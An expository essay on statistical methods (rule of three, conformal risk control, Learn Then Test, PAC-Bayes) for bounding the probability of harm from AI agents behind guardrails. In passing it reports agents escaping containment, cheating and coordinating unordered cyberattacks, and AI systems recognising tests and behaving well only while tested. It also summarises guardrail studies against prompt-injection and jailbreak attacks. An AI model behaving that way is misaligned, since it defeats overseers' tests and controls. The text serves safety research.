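# Frequentist coverage guarantees as a basis for bounds on harm from AI

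## Three things a bound on harm can rest on

A bound on harm is a number that the true probability of a harmful outcome should not exceed. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass strict safety certification, and some researchers want AI systems to meet a comparable quantitative standard.

A coverage guarantee is one way to justify a bound on harm. It applies to a procedure for turning data into bounds, and it means that across repeated samples the procedure gives a correct bound at least a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Statisticians call this approach frequentist because it treats a probability as how often something would happen over many repetitions. The two main alternatives are Bayesian bounds, which start from weights on rival hypotheses and update them as data come in, and bounds from imprecise probability, which start from a whole set of probabilities.

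Each of these methods can produce the same statement, such as "the chance that this action causes harm is at most 0.03%", but they rest on different assumptions. Coverage guarantees need data that represent the cases to come. Bayesian bounds need a prior that gives some weight to the truth. Imprecise-probability bounds need a set of probabilities that contains the true one.

### The decision a guardrail has to make

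An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending emails, running commands on a computer or moving money. A guardrail is a component that scores each action the agent proposes and blocks the ones that look too risky. Whoever installs a guardrail must decide how much risk to tolerate, and then needs an upper bound on the risk of each action, because a best guess can as easily be too low as too high. The need has become pressing. In September 2026 the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio described, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, several months in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had ordered.

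A failed test before release shows that something is wrong, but a passed test is weak evidence of safety, as Bengio argued in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. Conditions in use may differ from those in the test, attackers may try things the testers did not think of, and an AI system may recognise a test and behave well while it lasts. Bengio proposed estimating each action's risk anew when the agent proposes it.

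*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a short proof that no program can sort agents into safe and unsafe without error. For any program that tries, one can build an agent that runs the program on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, making a dangerous request if the verdict is "safe" and a harmless one if it is "unsafe". The program is always wrong about that agent. The proof needs only one such agent per program, so it does not show that checkers do badly on the agents companies actually build. How often they do badly on those agents is a question about frequencies, which is a reason to ask for a probability bound.

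Suppose a company has put a guardrail on an agent that works in its software systems. The guardrail gives each proposed action a score from 0 to 1 and blocks every action that scores above a threshold. The company has logged 10,000 actions, and reviewers have labelled each one harmful or harmless. Harm here is a yes-or-no event, such as the agent destroying a file that nobody can recover or sending a customer's records to a stranger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) also treats harm this way. The company wants to know what it can say about the next action.

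### World model, specification, verifier

The most ambitious answer comes from a research programme called guaranteed-safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee and that producing one takes three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which changes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either with a full proof or with something weaker, such as a bound on the probability of a violation. For the company's agent, the world model would predict what follows if the agent deletes a directory, the specification would class losing unrecoverable files as a violation, and the verifier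 would compute an upper bound on the chance of such a loss and compare it with the company's limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc tests are level 1, a standard battery of tests is level 2, and a sound bound, which the true probability of failure cannot exceed, is level 9. They think a strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher. They use bridges to show what theory adds to trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

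The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", so if the model is wrong, even a flawless proof may not apply to the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Their definition also allows a distribution over world models, or a set of them, to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which a person can express as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify any particular probability.

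Scientist AI, the programme Bengio leads, would supply the probabilities from a Bayesian model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own. As a guardrail for an agent, it would compute the probability of various harms from a candidate action, and people would set the level of risk at which it blocks the action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the design, but states that the guarantee is relative to what the model could reasonably predict from its data and prior, not to the true process that generates events. The theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

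### What 95% confidence means

The company's log allows a bound with no world model at all. Take the easiest case, in which the reviewers found no harmful action among the 10,000. The harm rate need not be zero. Call it $p$, and assume the actions are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. The probability that one action is harmless is $1-p$, and the probability that $n$ in a row are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. How large could $p$ be before a clean log would count as a surprise? If a surprise is anything with a chance below 5%, the borderline value solves

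$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.03%, or one harmful action in 3,300. The factor of 3 comes from using 95% confidence; for 99% it rises to 4.6.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note aimed largely at surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe because no patient has yet come to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three in a million miles at 95% confidence, while a bound of one in a million holds at only about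 63% confidence.

$3/n$ is called a 95% bound because, if the company repeated the whole exercise many times, the bounds it reported would be correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate is. This percentage is the procedure's coverage. If the true rate is 0.03% or lower, a reported bound of 0.03% is correct. If the true rate is higher, that bound is wrong, but the company reports it only after a clean log, which turns up less than 5% of the time. Logs that contain harmful actions get higher bounds, about $4.7/n$ for one and $6.3/n$ for two, chosen to keep the total share of errors within 5%. In a simulation on the blog Decision Science News, with true rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, about 95% of the upper bounds are above the true rate.

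This is a property of the procedure. It does not mean that, given the clean log, there is a 95% probability that $p$ is below 0.03%, and the difference can be large. Suppose 1,000 companies have agents with a true harm rate of 0.05%, and each company has its own log of 10,000 actions. About seven of them get a clean log and announce a bound of 0.03%, and another 34 or so find one harmful action and announce 0.047%. Both bounds are too low. The other 960 announce a bound that is high enough, so the procedure is right 96% of the time, which meets the guarantee, but it is wrong for every company with a clean log.

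The bound is also a rate per action. An agent with a harm rate of 0.03% that takes another 10,000 actions will do harm three times on average. To show a rate below one in a million, a company would need about three million trials without harm.

### Data that represent the cases to come

The derivation holds for any guardrail, any agent and any mix of actions in the log, as long as the logged actions and the future ones come from the same source. Guarantees like this are called distribution-free because they hold whatever distribution produced the data.

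For some purposes it is enough that cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This condition is weaker than i.i.d. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of sampling without replacement, and the company might draw its 10,000 actions at random in this way from a store of a million. Each draw slightly changes what remains, so the draws are not independent, but no order is more probable than another. Exchangeability supports claims about the next case. If exactly one of the 10,000 logged actions and the next action is harmful, it is equally likely to be in any of the 10,001 positions. The probability that all the logged actions are harmless and the next one is harmful is therefore at most 1 in 10,001.

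Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a model's output into a set of plausible answers, is based on this kind of argument about order. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that its coverage guarantee holds even if the model's uncertainty estimates are arbitrarily bad. A bad model produces sets that are too large to be useful, but they still contain the right answer at the guaranteed rate.

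The assumption's great attraction is that people can do something to make it true. The company can learn about the actions in its store by drawing a random sample from them. It cannot draw a random sample from next month's actions, and Dalrymple and colleagues focus their objection on this limit. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and then the million clean miles no longer represent conditions on the road. Dalrymple and colleagues think one should assume that such a shift will happen with powerful AI, since its use will create unprecedented situations.

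### A prior or a set that contains the truth

A company that wants a probability for $p$ itself has to say how plausible it considered each possible rate before it saw the log. These weights are the prior. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the observed data under that rate, then rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior. Suppose the company considers only two harm rates, 0.01% and 0.1%, and initially finds them equally plausible. A clean log of 10,000 has a probability of about 37% under the lower rate and about 0.005% under the higher one, so the lower rate is roughly 8,000 times as probable in the posterior.

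Now suppose the true rate is 0.03%, which is not on the list. As the log grows, the posterior settles on 0.01%, the listed rate that fits the data better, and understates the harm by a factor of three no matter how much data the company collects. Realizability rules this out by assuming that the true process is among the hypotheses and has a weight above zero. The bounds in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which are based on the most cautious theory that is still plausible, also depend on this assumption.

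Even when the truth is on the list, the prior can change the answer. After 10,000 clean trials, a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, gives a 95% upper limit of almost $3/n$. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no information, gives about $1.9/n$. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, take such disagreements as a reason to put real knowledge into the prior. They also warn that using an upper bound for the sake of caution can lead to bad decisions. For example, a new tool with 100 clean trials has a bound of 3%, while an old tool that did harm 50 times in 10,000 has a bound of about 0.6%. A company that always picks the tool with the lower bound would choose the old one, which it knows to be harmful, over a new one that may well be safer.

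Someone who cannot defend any single prior can use several. A credal set is a set of probability distributions, and the upper probability of harm is the highest that any member of the set assigns. If the company allows for every rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, its bound before it uses the log is 0.1%. The bound holds because the set includes the true rate of 0.03%, but it is more than three times too high, so a guardrail that relies on it will block acceptable actions. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), credal sets are classically used for doubt about the prior and about how to interpret a safety specification. Guaranteed-safe AI uses sets similarly for human behaviour, which is too complex to model both accurately and legibly. The world model can list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier must then check the specification against all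 of them.

Logged data cannot prove that the prior or the hypothesis set includes the true hypothesis, an assumption called realizability, or that next month will resemble this one. Random sampling lets a frequentist justify the assumption that the data represent a population that already exists, while a Bayesian has no equally mechanical way to justify realizability. That is a real advantage, but a limited one for a guardrail, which has to judge actions that have not happened yet.

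A more realistic log contains some harmful actions, and the company wants to use it to decide where to set the threshold. The 3/n bound is valid for a guardrail whose design and threshold the company fixed before it saw the labels, but choosing them afterward can make the bound wrong. Suppose a company tries 100 guardrail designs, each of which lets harm through at a true rate of 0.05%, and tests each on a fresh 10,000 actions. There is about an even chance that at least one design lets no harm through in its test. The company would naturally keep that design and report a bound of 0.03%, which is below the true rate. To use the same labels both to pick a threshold and to bound the harm at that threshold, the company needs a rule that accounts for the picking.

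## Calibration on held-out data: conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Calibration provides such a rule. The company sets aside labelled actions that were not used to build the guardrail (a calibration set) and chooses the threshold with a procedure that accounts for its being chosen from these actions. Conformal prediction applies this method to sets of possible answers. Conformal risk control applies it to any loss that has a fixed maximum and shrinks as the guardrail gets more cautious, so it can bound harm directly.

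These methods require very little of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates describe conformal prediction as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one. The company can apply it to a commercial model it can only query, a neural network nobody understands, or a hand-written rule. The guarantee holds for the number of labelled cases the company has, whereas many statistical results hold only approximately and for large samples. Because the guarantee holds even when the scores are bad, it suits AI safety, where a company often has to use one poorly understood model to judge another.

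A scorer that behaved differently after calibration would break the guarantee. A fixed scorer can do that only if the later cases look different from the calibration cases, which would mean the cases were not exchangeable.

Conformal prediction can also use prior knowledge. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to apply it to a Bayesian model, using the model's posterior probabilities as the scores. If the model is right, then under some technical conditions the prediction sets are the smallest on average that any conformal method can produce. A bad prior only makes the sets larger, whereas it can make a purely Bayesian bound wrong.

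### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose the guardrail includes a classifier that gives a probability to each of four possible outcomes of an action: no lasting effect, a change the company can undo, permanent loss of data, and disclosure of private data. Nobody knows whether these probabilities are accurate. The company has 999 labelled actions that were not used to train the classifier. It wants a set of outcomes that contains the true one 99% of the time, so the error rate it accepts, $\alpha$, is 1%.

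The most widely used version of the method, split conformal prediction, starts by giving each calibration action a score, here one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the outcome that really happened. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong. The company then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 999$ this is the 990th score. Say it is 0.94. For a new action, the prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be 0.94 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 6%. If the agent wants to delete a directory and the classifier gives 80% to a reversible change, 15% to permanent loss, 4% to no effect and 1% to disclosure, the set contains the reversible change and the permanent loss.

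The proof that the set works uses only the ranks of the scores, so it doesn't depend on how the classifier arrived at its probabilities. The new action's score, computed with its true outcome, joins the 999 calibration scores to make 1,000. Exchangeability makes every ordering of these scores equally probable, so (leaving ties aside) the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1, the lowest, to 1,000. The true outcome is in the set exactly when the new score is no higher than the 990th-lowest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 990 or lower. The probability of that is 990 in 1,000, or 99%.

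With a continuous score, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$. If the company asks for an error rate below $1/(n+1)$, however, the position in the formula is higher than $n$, the number of calibration scores. The threshold is then infinite, and every set contains all four outcomes, so it always includes the true one but gives the company no information.

The classifier's quality affects only the size of the sets. If the scores are random noise, an extreme case that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the method returns a random selection of answers just large enough to reach the target coverage.

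The company can turn these sets into a bound on harm by blocking every action whose set includes permanent loss or disclosure. A harmful action then gets through only if its set misses the true outcome, which happens for at most 1% of actions. The bound is looser than necessary because the 1% also includes sets that miss a harmless outcome. The 1% is also an average over all kinds of action, so the rate for money transfers alone could be much higher.

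### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control drops the sets and works with the loss itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a setting $\lambda$ that makes a system more conservative as it rises. For the company's guardrail, let it block every action that scores $1-\lambda$ or more. At $\lambda = 1$ it blocks everything. Give each calibration action $i$ a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, which is 1 if the action is harmful and the guardrail would let it through at that setting, and 0 otherwise. The loss can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, and it never exceeds a maximum $B$, which is 1 here. For a target $\alpha$, the rule is to use the smallest $\lambda$ for which

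$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss on the next action is then at most $\alpha$. For the company, the expected loss is the probability that the next action is harmful and gets through.

Take a log of 10,000 actions in which reviewers found 40 harmful ones, and a target of 0.1%. The number of harmful actions that get through, plus one, must be at most 0.1% of 10,001, so nine may pass. The company sorts the 40 harmful actions by score and finds that the tenth-lowest has a score of 0.38. Blocking from 0.38 upwards lets exactly nine through, so that is the threshold. The same calculation for other targets, with invented scores, gives this:

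| Target $\alpha$ | Harmful actions that may pass | Block scores from | Harmless actions blocked (of 9,960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 0.70 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 0.38 | 190 |
| 0.05% | 4 | 0.22 | 640 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.05 | 3,900 |
| 0.005% | no setting qualifies | 0 | 9,960 |

The reason for the extra $B$ is in the proof. If the company could already see the next action's loss, it would have $n+1$ losses and would choose the smallest setting, $\lambda'$, at which their average was at most $\alpha$. This setting does not depend on the order of the actions, and by exchangeability the next action is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$. Its expected loss at $\lambda'$ is therefore the average loss, which is at most $\alpha$.

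In reality the company has not seen the last loss, but it knows that this loss is at most $B$. Replacing the loss with $B$ cannot lower the average, so the setting that passes the test is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. Since losses never rise with caution, the expected loss at that setting is also at most $\alpha$. The term $B/(n+1)$ comes from treating the next action as the worst possible case. Conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the truth, and the $+1$ in its formula comes from the same worst-case assumption.

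Even if no harmful action in the log gets through, the left side of the inequality is still $1/10{,}001$, or just under 0.01%, which explains the last row of the table. No setting can meet a target below that, however good the guardrail is, so the rule falls back on the most cautious setting and blocks everything. To certify a target of one in a million, the company would need at least 999,999 labelled actions.

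The floor also rises with the largest possible loss. Suppose the company measures harm in dollars and caps the loss from one action at \$1 million. With the same log, the smallest expected loss it can certify is \$1 million divided by 10,001, or about \$100 per action, even if no action in the log caused a loss. The method does not apply without a known cap.

When the target is above the floor, the guardrail is almost as permissive as the target allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$ for independent draws, non-negative losses and continuous scores. They tested the method on a model that marks polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage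 points, so many individual splits exceeded the target.

### On average, or with 95% confidence

The spread across splits arises because the guarantee applies to the expected loss, averaged over both the next action and the calibration logs that the company might have drawn. The company has only one log, and if that log happens to contain too few low-scoring harmful actions, the threshold will be too lenient.

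The size of this effect follows from the rank argument. Suppose many companies use the rule with a target of 0.1%, each with its own log of 10,000 actions from an agent like the one above. The true rate of harm that gets through averages 0.1% across the companies, but about 46% of them have a rate above 0.1%, and one in 20 has a rate above 0.157%. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of true coverage for conformal prediction. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

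The company can instead control risk with high probability. It picks a small failure rate $\delta$, such as 5%, and uses a procedure that chooses a setting with a true risk above $\alpha$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of logs. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two such methods. Risk-controlling prediction sets are for losses that fall steadily as caution rises. Learn Then Test also covers losses that do not, but usually gives looser bounds.

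Learn Then Test starts by assuming that each possible setting is unsafe, meaning that its true risk is above $\alpha$. The company certifies a setting only if, under that assumption, so few harmful actions would be unlikely to get through in the log. If harmful actions got through at a rate of exactly 0.1%, one would expect ten in a log of 10,000. The chance of seeing four or fewer is 2.9%, and the chance of seeing five or fewer is 6.7%. So at 95% confidence the guardrail may let through four harmful actions in the log instead of nine, and it then blocks 640 harmless actions instead of 190, as the table above shows.

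Testing many settings brings back the problem of picking a winner. One of the two standard solutions applies when the settings have a natural order. The company fixes that order before looking at the labels, starts with the most cautious setting, and moves towards permissive ones until a test fails. Each test can use the full 5% error rate, because the company can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

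When the candidates have no natural order, the simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of candidates. In the earlier example, a company tried 100 guardrail designs and kept one with a clean log. With the correction, each design's bound can have at most a 0.05% chance of being wrong, which raises the bound for a clean log of 10,000 actions from 0.03% to about 0.076%. The new bound is correct, since all 100 designs had a true harm rate of 0.05%.

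Requiring 95% confidence also raises the lowest target that can pass. If no harmful action gets through in the log, that target is 0.03% by the rule of three, which is three times the lowest target for control on average. The high-probability methods also assume independent draws, while conformal risk control needs only exchangeability.

Which guarantee suits a company depends on how often it recalibrates. If it draws a new log every week, lenient and strict weeks balance out, and its results over time will be close to the average. If it calibrates once and runs the guardrail for a year, the whole year depends on one draw, and a guarantee with a 46% chance of missing the target is hard to call a harm bound.

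### Rare, severe losses

An average treats a thousand losses of \$1,000 the same as one loss of \$1 million. Insurers and banks often use conditional value-at-risk instead, which is the average loss over the worst cases, for instance the worst 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether conformal risk control could control this measure, and Yeh and colleagues showed that it can.

They start from a known fact about this measure. For any fixed cutoff $t$, the average loss over the worst 1% is at most

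$$t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L - t,\, 0)]}{0.01}.$$

This expression is the ordinary average of a transformed loss, which multiplies the part of the loss above the cutoff by 100. The transformed loss still falls as caution rises, so the same rule applies to it. The company has to choose $t$ without looking at the calibration data, for example by using a separate set of actions.

The transformation also magnifies the worst case. With a cap of \$1 million per action, the single unseen loss counts for up to \$100 million, so the lowest tail average one can certify from 10,000 actions is about \$10,000. A catastrophe that never appeared in the log affects the calculation only through the cap. The cap is a judgement about the worst that could happen, and no amount of calibration data can check it.

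Calibration after training can also make a model less useful, because the training did not take the threshold into account. Yeh and colleagues therefore build calibration into training. In each training step they split a small batch of examples in two, calibrate on one half, measure the calibrated model's performance on the other, and adjust the model to improve it. On tumour images and in a simulation of a battery operator trading electricity, this improved average performance while the risk bound still held. The company would still calibrate on fresh data at the end, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the training went.

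Some versions of these methods also give bounds that hold with high probability. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) bounds tail measures of the losses from each candidate prompt for a language model. In its example, an organisation choosing among 25 chatbot prompts wants 95% confidence that the 80th percentile of a toxicity score stays below 0.125.

### When more caution does not always reduce harm

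Every method so far except Learn Then Test assumes that losses fall as the guardrail gets more cautious. This assumption can fail. For example, an agent moving a database might delete the old copy before it writes the new one. If the guardrail blocks the second step, the data is lost, so blocking everything is no longer a safe fallback.

The assumption also fails for the share of harmful actions among those the guardrail allows, which many people would rather bound. A stricter threshold can raise this share by removing mostly harmless actions. The company's 0.1% is a share of all proposed actions, so a guardrail that blocks 95% of proposals could meet that target while 2% of the actions it allows are harmful.

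Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that without this assumption conformal risk control can fail almost completely, with an expected loss close to the maximum $B$. Their counterexample resembles the company with 100 guardrail designs. Every setting but the last is unsafe, and the losses at each setting are random and independent of those at the others. With enough settings, one is almost sure to look safe in the log by luck, and the rule selects it. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but makes the guardrail very strict if the losses go up and down a lot between settings.

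Two papers from 2026 instead measure how much the guarantee weakens. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) assumes that the company chooses among $m$ settings on a fixed list. The expected loss can then exceed the target by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{\log m / n}$, and they proved that this rate is the best possible for the conformal rule. Going from 100 to 200 settings raises the excess only slightly, but the excess shrinks slowly with more data. For $m = 100$ settings and $n = 10{,}000$ cases, their bound on the excess is 1.78 percentage points.

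That excess is tolerable for a target of 20% but far too large for a target of 0.1%. By this formula, reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take more than 300 million labelled actions. The formula does not account for how rarely losses occur, and Aldirawi and colleagues give tighter versions for losses that vary little. For rare yes-or-no harms, the company is better off with Learn Then Test. With 100 candidate settings in no particular order, the company can certify a harm rate of at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence, for any setting that lets through at most one harmful action in the log.

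Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, relates the excess to stability, which is how much the outcome changes when one case enters or leaves the calibration set. If the loss falls steadily, the conformal rule is perfectly stable and the original guarantee holds. For the share of errors among the cases a system does not withhold, the excess depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case drops out. If the largest such move averages five places, a company with 10,000 actions and a target of 0.1% gets an excess of about 0.1 percentage points, as large as the target. This average depends on the unknown distribution, and Angelopoulos suggests estimating it by resampling the data. A bound that relies on this estimate is not strictly distribution-free.

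### What calibration has certified for language models

Before calibrating anything, a company can work out how much it will have to block. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a system that withholds some answers so that the error rate among the rest is at most $\alpha$. If the error rate without withholding is $\mu$, then any method must withhold at least a share

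$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of all cases, because even a perfect scorer has to remove the surplus errors. For a model that makes 24% errors when it extracts names from text, a target of 10% means withholding at least 15.6% of the answers. In the company's log the harm rate is 0.4% and the target is 0.1%, so at least 0.3% of actions, about 30, would have to go. The guardrail above blocks 221, and the difference is due to how imperfectly it ranks actions. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with six open models. At strict targets, the strongest of three statistical tests certified only 80 of them, mostly because the models' error rates were far above the target to begin with.

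The closest match to the company's problem is *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of guardrails made from a general-purpose language model. Many commercial models return only a verdict to block or allow, so there is no score to put a threshold on. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues instead vary the instructions to the model, looking for ones that pass as many harmless requests as possible while missing at most a share $\alpha$ of attacks, with 90% confidence.

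Their simpler procedure writes 20 candidate prompts from training data, tests each on held-out attacks with a Bonferroni correction, and keeps the certified prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. Their other procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to the test results. This would ordinarily spoil the held-out data, because the prompts would adapt to it. CRISP limits the information the search receives by releasing only coarse answers about the held-out attacks, and it stops when a fixed budget of answers runs out.

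On BIPIA, a collection of malicious instructions hidden in harmless content, a plain prompt for gpt-5.4-mini missed 38% of attacks. With a target miss rate of 10%, CRISP missed 1% on fresh test data, but it passed only 78% of harmless requests, compared with 93% for the plain prompt. With a target of 30%, CRISP missed 18% and passed 89%. The simpler procedure could not certify any prompt in four of twelve settings. Every certified prompt stayed within its target on the test data.

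These targets of 10% to 30% are far above the harm rates in the company's table, but they apply only to attacks. If 1% of requests are attacks and 10% of those are missed, 0.1% of all requests are attacks that get through. This conversion requires knowing the share of attacks in future traffic, which attackers decide. Jawad and colleagues also state that the guarantee does not cover an attacker who keeps trying variations until one works. A separate test of that strategy gave encouraging results, though without a guarantee. The prompt certified at 10% missed at most 7% of attacks even with 100 tries per attack, while prompts from two standard optimisers missed 80%.

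Scarce data limit how low a company can set its risk targets, and therefore how finely it can calibrate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each kind of field in an AI agent's tool calls, the structured commands through which the agent acts. The company defines the loss as a field that violates the policy and gets through. A kind of field with 500 calibration examples cannot have a risk target below 0.2%, and the method pools kinds that it cannot certify individually.

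*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests both sorts of guarantee on medical summaries. It uses conformal risk control to flag unsupported sentences in a model's summary, and Learn Then Test to show doctors source sentences that the summary may have left out. Both targets were 15%. At this target and 95% confidence, Learn Then Test needs at least 19 calibration documents, because $0.85^{19}$ is just below 5%. When it certifies nothing, it shows the whole source. Averaged over 100 random splits of each of five datasets, the share of documents with an unflagged false sentence ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% across datasets, and the share of omissions that went unshown ranged from 2.0% to 10.4%.

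To provide this safety, the system showed doctors 62% to 72% of the source sentences on the three datasets with the longest documents, which left them a lot to read. In a small study of 75 reviews by clinicians, the share of omissions that they or the system caught rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. The labels behind the guarantee came from a language model, GPT-5. On one of the datasets, its agreement with clinicians about omissions was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between two clinicians. The method bounds the rate of errors as judged by the labeller, so a harm bound for the company's agent would likewise depend on its reviewers' judgments.

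Companies can also use held-out sampling to measure a risk without setting a threshold. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, bound the probability that a language model gives catastrophic help, such as instructions for a chemical weapon or a cyberattack, during a multi-turn conversation. Their framework, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful goals. For each goal, they wrote 100 related but milder questions and linked those with similar meanings into a network. They defined four ways of drawing a random conversation from these questions. One draws questions at random and sometimes adds text meant to break the model's safeguards, and two follow links through the network. The fourth moves closer to the harmful goal when the model answers and further away when it refuses.

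For each goal and each way of drawing them, the paper sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic, and computed a 95% confidence interval. The median interval ranged from 0–7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier to 72.1–93.5% for DeepSeek-R1, both on cybercrime goals. With 50 samples, the upper end cannot be lower than 7.1%, even if the model never fails. The results are most informative as lower bounds on danger. In 157 of 160 cybercrime cases, the lower end of DeepSeek-R1's interval was well above the success rate of asking the same questions one at a time.

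C3LLM satisfies the i.i.d. assumption because the researchers draw every conversation from a distribution they specified. Its intervals are therefore about as trustworthy as the judge. But they apply only to that distribution, and a real attacker does not have to draw from it.

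## PAC-Bayes: certifying a learned model on its own training data

Every calibration method above needs labelled cases that were not used to build the guardrail. Labels cost money, and a company with only 800 of them may want to train on all 800. PAC-Bayes is a family of bounds that lets the company do this and still bound harm using the same cases. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a learning theory term for guarantees that hold with high probability, up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the method's use of a prior and a posterior, but the guarantee is frequentist.

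A model's performance on its training data is, by itself, weak evidence of how it will do on new data. For example, a guardrail could store the 40 harmful actions in the company's log, block them if they come up again and allow everything else. It would make no errors on the log, so the rule of three, which is meant for guardrails fixed in advance, would bound its error rate at 0.03%. But it would let through nearly every new harmful action, so its error rate on new actions would be about 0.4%.

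The Bonferroni correction can handle 100 candidate designs, but training chooses among far more. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and dividing the 5% error probability equally among them leaves almost none for each.

### Dividing the 5% unequally

The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose that, before it looks at the labels, the company gives each possible model $h$ a share $P(h)$ of the 5%, with shares that add up to at most one. For a model that makes no errors on $n$ cases, the bound is then roughly

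$$\frac{\ln(1/0.05) + \ln(1/P(h))}{n}.$$

The first term is the 3 in the rule of three. The second accounts for having picked $h$ after seeing the data. For a model with a share of 1%, the second term is $\ln 100 = 4.6$, which gives the 0.076% of the Bonferroni example. For a model with a share of one half, it is only 0.7. The probability that a model's bound is wrong is at most 5% times the model's share, so the chance that any of the bounds is wrong is at most 5%. The company can therefore train however it likes and use the bound for the resulting model.

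PAC-Bayes extends this idea from single models to distributions over models. The shares $P$ become the prior, or reference distribution. The distribution $Q$ that the company has after training is the posterior. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use a standard version of the bound for i.i.d. data and losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ cases, every $Q$ satisfies

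$$L(Q) \le \hat{L}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L(Q)$ is the true risk, the expected loss on a new case of a model drawn at random from $Q$, and $\hat{L}(Q)$ is the empirical risk, the average loss of such models on the training cases. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior $P$. It is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over models $h$ drawn from $Q$, and is zero when $Q$ equals $P$. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one model $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/P(h))$, the corresponding term in the simpler formula. As before, $\delta$ is the failure rate.

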